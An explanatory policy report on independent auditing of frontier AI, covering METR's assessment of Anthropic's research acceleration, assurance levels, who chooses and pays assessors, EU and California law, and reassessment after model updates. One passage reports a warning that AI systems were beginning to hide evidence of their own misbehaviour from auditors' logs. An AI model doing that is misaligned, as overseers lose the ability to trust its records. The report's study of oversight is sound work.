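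| METR's finding | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The benchmark index grew 1.9 times as fast | Partly. Benchmark scores for released models are available, but the estimate also uses unreleased ones |
| Growth in training compute was not the cause | Very little without Anthropic's internal figures |
| AI use caused about 80% of the acceleration | Very little, since this is a judgement from internal data and interviews |
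| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Not the analysis, which Anthropic redacted, but later progress will test the forecast |
| Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration | The public report, but not the private version or the other data that METR compared it with |

The first finding depends partly on the unreleased models. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models. Someone using only public models would have less reason to think that progress had sped up at all. An assessor who is not allowed to publish anything about internal models, as in Transluce's pilot, could not report such a finding.

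Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other developers go faster, worsening the risk. This is a good reason to keep technical methods from competitors, but a weaker one to keep them from a second assessor who accepts the same confidentiality rules. A second opinion would be valuable because METR's and Anthropic's researchers are both unsure how to interpret the evidence.

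METR published an unwelcome conclusion despite the redactions. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The comparison required inside access, so the case supports giving assessors deep access, although it is a poor example of transparency.

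The assessment also had consequences. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

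METR's figures will probably go out of date quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. METR's forecast about bottlenecks covers 12 months, but METR has little confidence in it, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

### Four levels of assurance

A buyer can see from a kettle's certificate what kind of assessment it rests on. AI assessments have no equivalent label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from more auditing, although not every contributor endorses every claim.

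| Level | What the audit provides | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
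| AAL-3 | A fuller view of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the organisation as well as the model, because risk depends on how software, computing hardware and management work together. A model may pass every test and still be stolen because the company secures it poorly. A company can also cause harm with a model it never releases. METR took this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examining the participating companies' most capable internal models and how the companies used and monitored AI. It intends to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for product launches.

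Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further than management-system certification. Auditors would test the systems, check the company's specific claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

They say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and recommend research and trials to change this. The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, where an auditor has to rule out deception. That requires knowing that the company has no undisclosed model, that it has not edited the records, and that customers use the model it submitted. AI auditors have no routine and reliable way to account for all the computing power a company uses.

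Even an honest company might supply misleading records. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so an auditor also has to protect the logs from the model. There is also more material than people can read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive to share directly, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that their AI analysts often missed key details or were overconfident.

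Brundage and colleagues wrote before the autumn arrangements existed, so placing these on the AAL scale requires interpretation. CAISI's tests fit AAL-1 because they mostly examine what particular models can do. Transluce's pilot also fits there, because OpenAI chooses the models and decides on further access. Apollo's project and METR's work at OpenAI go somewhat further because they include access to training records, but both are limited in scope. METR's embedded team at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. Reaching that level will depend on METR using its access to examine security, misuse and decision-making as well as alignment. METR's study of research acceleration had the access expected at AAL-2 but answered only one question.

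None of these arrangements comes close to AAL-3. Goodfire's work is hard to place on the scale because the scale is for independent conclusions, and Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI improve its models.

The paper also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. METR's acceleration estimate, for example, could expire when the company completes a much stronger model. The rule would work only if someone outside the company learned of such changes, which again requires continuing access.

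### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, and an assessor can depend on a company for access as well as money. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. It reported commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. However, AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Even an unpaid assessor has some reason to be agreeable if it wants to be chosen again.

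Accenture's role raises the more familiar problem of a conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for outside evaluation, and Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI.

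One proposal is to license private assessors. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* summarises a version from Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose to be certified by one of these organisations and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. A verification organisation that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023, in which the private regulator could also impose meaningful penalties on the developer.

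Competing assessors might develop better tests, and Freedman hopes they could keep technical facts separate from political choices. Brundage and colleagues add that using private auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, staff and speed. Offering developers legal protection would also give them a reason to accept assessment before any law required it.

Scholl thinks incentives would ruin a system of licensed AI verification organisations, as they ruined credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. If an agency refused a package the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient one. The agencies had government recognition, as the verification organisations would, but they lost business immediately if they were strict, while the penalties for lax ratings came roughly a decade later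 and never threatened their survival. Scholl expects licensed AI assessors to apply the minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as they can.

Customers may not correct this. Building buyers usually want strict fire rules because their own property could burn, but Scholl argues that some AI buyers would prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people.

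The comparison with ratings is persuasive about incentives, but it does not show how often AI assessors would give in to them. Assessors who depend on donations and their reputation among researchers may resist longer than firms that depend on fees. Careless assessments are also harder to detect in AI. Investors eventually found out which loans had failed and could see that the ratings had been wrong, but if a dangerous model happens to cause no disaster before it is replaced, nobody may discover that its assessor was careless.

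Pooled funding, in which every developer pays into a common fund that pays the assessors, would solve part of the problem. But if developers chose their own assessors, a strict assessor could still lose all its clients. Someone other than the developers also has to choose the assessors, as in the Gujarat reform.

Random assignment would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient assessor, and people discussed it as a remedy for the rating agencies. Scholl replies that it would also remove the competition that the licensing proposal relies on to drive improvement. This seems too pessimistic, because an assigning body could give more work to assessors who find faults that others missed, so they would compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing the developer. The body would need a way to check their accuracy, such as comparing their findings with a second team's or testing them on a model with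 a planted fault. Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable assessors, and few organisations can currently examine a frontier training run.

Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The overseer would be a non-profit that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the AI industry.

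An overseer that only read auditors' paperwork could make the same mistake as Britain's accreditation body, which trusted the certifiers of building products too readily. To avoid this, an overseer would have to re-examine some AI companies itself, with at least as much access as the auditors had. It would also have to be willing to close down a bad auditor. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and for now even fewer organisations can audit a frontier AI company.

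## What laws and standards require of AI assessments now

METR and the other assessors inside AI companies are there by invitation. A law could make such visits compulsory, as EU law does for the notified bodies that audit makers of breast implants. The EU and California have passed laws about assessing AI, and standards bodies and certifiers have added their own rules, but none of these requires anyone to certify a frontier model. They mostly supply procedures, records and rules for assessors, so others would still have to write the missing requirements and test methods.

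### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies AI systems by their use. A system is high-risk if it falls into one of eight listed areas, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, hiring and credit, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs third-party assessment, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must show that it has met requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act gives the permitted routes for showing this (European Commission, *Article 43*).

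| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as emotion recognition, whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system for which such standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| System in any of the other seven areas | The provider |
| AI in a product that has its own safety law | Whoever that law requires, with the AI requirements added |

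Software that helps control an electricity grid can therefore be high-risk without anyone outside the company having to assess it. The Commission may later extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Providers' own declarations won't give it much evidence for that decision. It would learn more by re-testing a random sample of self-assessed systems, as the engineers in Gujarat re-measured boiler smoke.

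Self-assessment has three steps, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality-management system meets the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the way it developed and monitors the system matches that documentation. ISO/IEC calls this first-party assessment, and it ends in a declaration.

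Under Annex VII, a notified body checks similar things but has more power to look beyond the documents. It can examine the training and test data, ask for further tests, and run its own if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can access the model itself only after exhausting other reasonable means. If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", valid for up to four years in the listed areas, and audits the quality system periodically. As the certificate's name suggests, the assessment is largely of documents. PIP's auditors also had a design file, and the power to test matters only if a notified body uses it.

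### Standards that are not ready

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. Manufacturers of products such as kettles normally comply with European safety law this way. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and a standard is supposed to define that in terms a laboratory can check.

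The European standards bodies are late. Their first draft standard for the Act, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the late standards and late national arrangements for assessment. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Another law firm, Cobalt, gives the same reasons for the delay and adds that the Commission's guidelines were also still in development.

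The old date posed the greatest risk to makers of biometric systems. Without harmonised standards or common specifications (substitutes that the Commission can write), they have to use a notified body, and there may not have been one available. BSI and the German testing company DEKRA both want to become notified bodies. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that neither had announced its designation by mid-October 2026, although the Dutch accreditation body had accredited DEKRA in March. DEKRA's certificates will not count under the Act until a government designates it.

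Under the Omnibus, notified bodies that already assess medical devices or machinery may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI inside them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products apply, so the arrangement helps firms that want to prepare early but won't replace proper designation. The European Union also requires the Commission itself to assess a system if a company builds it on its own general-purpose model, it needs third-party assessment, and it falls under the Commission's AI Office. This at least prevents the company from choosing a lenient assessor.

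### General-purpose models have duties but no certificate

The EU AI Act covers frontier models under its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. It does not class them as high-risk systems, because they have no single use. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate such a model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not provide for a notified body, certificate or CE marking for these models.

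Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, then argues in a report to the AI Office that the model stays within that level. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitably qualified. The search could be, for instance, a public call lasting 20 working days.

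The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test a frontier model well and a company should not have to hire an incompetent one. But it means the models that are hardest to test are the most likely to go without an outside test. The Code also lets the company choose both its evaluators and its pass mark.

The AI Office is the main safeguard against a weak report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than any METR has at Anthropic. But the Office supervises after the fact, because a company doesn't need its approval to release a model. A harmonised standard for these duties could bring a presumption of conformity here too, though it would first need the missing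 measurands.

### California registers auditors that nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California is the first state to regulate who may audit AI.

Both laws concern a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the law's text and its earlier versions. The law defines a covered audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version would have covered audits of whether the AI itself meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements. The change moved the audit from the product to the organisation. California's existing frontier law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so an auditor might check whether a company has one and follows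 it. Measuring how much a model helps with nerve agents may not count as a covered audit.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state. The rules for registered auditors are in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026):

- an auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would impair its independence, though it may accept reasonable pay for the audit
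- it may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company
- its staff may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit
- it may not assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months

Some of these requirements are weaker than in an earlier version, which barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. Auditors can now join the company as soon as the audit ends. Accountants are exempt from the list if they follow their own profession's standards.

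The auditor must give the company a signed report covering the scope, the results, the remedies for any deficiencies, and the limits of the audit, including gaps in access. If a company kept its auditors away from an important system, the report would have to say so. The auditor must also keep the supporting evidence for ten years. These requirements resemble those of Good Laboratory Practice, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

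SB 813 adds a second, voluntary tier. The state can designate a registered auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor shows that it can assess the risks of AI systems and choose suitable metrics. An IVO may charge market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result. It could still expect more business from a satisfied client, which is the same pressure that Gujarat's auditors were under.

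No developer has to hire an IVO or be audited to sell or run AI in California. The legal benefit of doing so shrank as the bill went through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version from March 2025 that gave civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. In the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The final law seems better for the public, because immunity would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier, but it leaves a careful developer with little legal reason to pay for an audit.

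A version of the bill from earlier in 2026, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would also have had a new state commission write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The final law only tells a state agency to consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO. AB 1405 similarly requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". California will register assessors before anyone has written the standard for the AI systems they assess.

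### Objections, and the plan to make testing compulsory

The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents the global software industry, opposed AB 1405 in August 2025. At that time, the bill would have started enrolling auditors in 2027. Other industry associations, including TechCA, also opposed it. The gap in standards is a good argument against the law, whoever makes it. A registration number may look like a mark of quality, but it shows only that the auditor filed its details and promised to follow the rules. The law requires the state's website to disclaim any endorsement, but auditors must print the number on their advertisements, which customers will see first. Registration also costs money, which matters more to a small research group than to a large accounting firm.

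Supporters answer that someone other than the developer has to check. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* gives the more practical reason that if a later law requires audits, the state will already have a list of auditors and rules against conflicts of interest. This is the better argument, since it takes years to build a profession. It also makes the two laws hard to judge on their own, because most of their value depends on an audit requirement that does not exist yet.

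Newsom then moved towards such a duty. On 18 September he ordered the agency to work faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports new deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry. The order also called in outside experts to consider an emergency "kill switch" for models, outside verification of companies' safety reports, and the placement of IVOs inside frontier laboratories.

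Their recommendations came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and should consider having officials assign evaluations instead of letting companies hire evaluators. One of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield, had earlier proposed a market of licensed private regulators. If the state assigned evaluations, companies could not choose their own evaluators, which is the part of that market that most worries its critics.

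The month before, Rif Saurous of METR had given the legislature a reason for doing so when he said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The same CalMatters report mentions a less helpful idea, a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which would fund public computing. It would make paid audits more expensive and raise nothing from assessors like METR that take no payment.

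The recommendations are not law, and they cover only catastrophic risks. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Newsom says the plan fills a gap left by the lack of federal rules. Even if California passes the whole plan, someone will still have to write the baseline standards.

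### Certificates a company can buy today

A company that wants a certificate now will most likely get one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in 2023. The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds, but it doesn't limit what a model may do. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and can leave out controls if it justifies why they are unnecessary. Buyers should therefore check the scope, since a certificate for a company's customer-support software would not cover the team that trains its models.

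ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. Accreditation bodies can now check ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers against a written standard, although Grenfell showed that the value of such checks depends on the effort put into them. Neither 42001 nor 42006 gives a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, for which the European standards bodies have been drafting their own quality-management standard.

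BSI, which already certifies organisations to 42001, announced three more schemes on 14 October 2026. The table follows Biometric Update's description.

| BSI scheme | Object of the assessment | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Documentation and quality system, plus data and model capabilities where applicable | Preparation for the EU procedure until BSI becomes a notified body |
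| Performance of language-model applications | The finished application, with its prompts, data and guardrails | An independent evaluation of the results |
| AI risk management | How the company controls the risks of one product or model | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |

BSI's performance scheme is the closest to ordinary product testing, such as testing a kettle. BSI tests the whole product rather than the model alone, and measures properties such as answer correctness, factual consistency and toxicity. The properties it lists don't include dangerous capabilities.

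The risk-management certificate is harder to interpret. It refers to a NIST framework and to ISO/IEC 23894, which are both guidance. They describe good practice but set no requirements that a product can pass or fail, so the assessor has to decide what counts as passing. A customer who sees the BSI mark should ask for those criteria as well as the names of the two documents. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. If the survey is right, the criteria matter a good deal, because many of those leaders will presumably look no further than the mark.

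### When is an updated model still the same system?

A kettle's certificate stays valid while the kettle stays the same, but AI developers may change a model's weights, instructions, tools or filters in any week. Assessments would expire before anyone could finish them if every file change made a new product, but a developer could replace the whole model and keep the old certificate if only a new product name did.

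In the EU, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count, according to European Commission text.

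This definition is sensible because it depends on the effect of a change, not its size. It is also slightly circular. To find out whether an update affects compliance and so requires a new assessment, the provider has to test the updated system, which is a large part of that assessment. In the self-assessed areas, the provider also makes this judgement about its own system. Providers gain by calling a change minor, because systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

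For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a different test. They treat a model as beginning with its main training run and remaining the same model whatever the same company does to it afterwards, so the company's duties continue. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than about a third of the original training compute. Compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, because someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that amount.

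ETSI, a European standards body, has tried to make reassessment routine through its specification TS 104 008, on "continuous auditing based conformity assessment". Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the process. The provider first collects every requirement that applies to its system and turns each into a metric with a threshold. Software then gathers logs, test results and data samples, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. A new cycle starts on a schedule or after an event such as a model update or a drop in performance. The provider can review the results itself, give an outside auditor access to them, or submit them to a certification body.

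The event triggers are the best part of the design because they could make a certificate lapse automatically when the system changes, without anyone having to tell the assessor. But the provider chooses the metrics and runs the measuring equipment, so an outside auditor sees what the provider's software collected. A danger that nobody has a metric for will also never change the status, however often the cycle runs.

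Frequent testing also needs its own decision rule. Suppose each weekly cycle has a 5% chance of failing a system that conforms. If the cycles are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Staff who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. If the provider instead reruns each failed cycle until it passes, a nonconforming system will eventually pass too.

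### An update one month later

Suppose a company sells a job-screening tool built on another developer's general-purpose model. Hiring is one of the areas where the EU lets companies assess their own systems. The company decides that the tool may wrongly reject at most 8% of qualified applicants, tests it on 400 qualified applications and finds 20 wrong rejections, or 5%. The standard uncertainty is about 1.1 percentage points, so the probability that the tool conforms is Φ((8 − 5)/1.1), or 99.7%. The company signs its declaration of conformity on 1 March 2028.

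On 1 April the developer updates the model and lets it run code. The company tests the tool on 400 new applications, and this time it wrongly rejects 30, or 7.5%. This rate is still under the limit, but the uncertainty is now 1.3 points and the probability of conforming has dropped to Φ(0.5/1.3), or about 65%.

The company could point out that the rise of 2.5 points has an uncertainty of 1.7 points and that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time. It could then argue that no change in compliance has been proven, so the update is not a substantial modification. A regulator could reply that the company has not shown with 95% confidence that the new version meets the limit, as it did for the old one. Both are right about the numbers but disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Putting it on the company would be safer, because otherwise a provider could avoid reassessment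 by testing too few applications to detect any change.

The documents that existed in March fare differently:

| Document from March | Effect of the April update |
|---|---|
| The company's EU declaration | It needs a new self-assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance, which the company judges first |
| The developer's report to the AI Office under the Code | The developer must revise it before the update if the change undermines its case that the risks are acceptable |
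| The company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | It stays valid, and a later audit may ask how the company handled the update |
| A performance report from a tester such as BSI | It still describes the March version |
| A covered audit in California | Neither new law requires another one |
| An ETSI-style conformity status | The update triggers a new cycle, and the tool passes or fails depending on the decision rule |

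The company could have avoided much of the argument by writing down in March that it would keep its current model until an updated one had passed the same test with 95% confidence. Under that rule, the April version would have failed, and the company would have stayed on the March version if the developer still offered it. Otherwise, it would have had to withdraw the tool or find another model.

A plan like this also has to detect small changes that add up. If each monthly update raised the rate of wrong rejections by 0.3 points, comparing each version with the last would probably never reveal the increase, because each comparison has an uncertainty of at least 1.5 points. After twelve updates the rate would be 8.6%, over the limit. The company should therefore compare every version with the limit and with the version it originally assessed.

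Planning is much harder for the developer of the underlying model than for the company, which knew in March what could go wrong with a hiring tool and how to count it. The developer can promise to repeat its tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks, but letting the model run code may give it abilities that those tests were not designed to find. If so, rerunning the March tests would not be enough, and the developer would need a new hazard analysis, as Boeing needed for MCAS.
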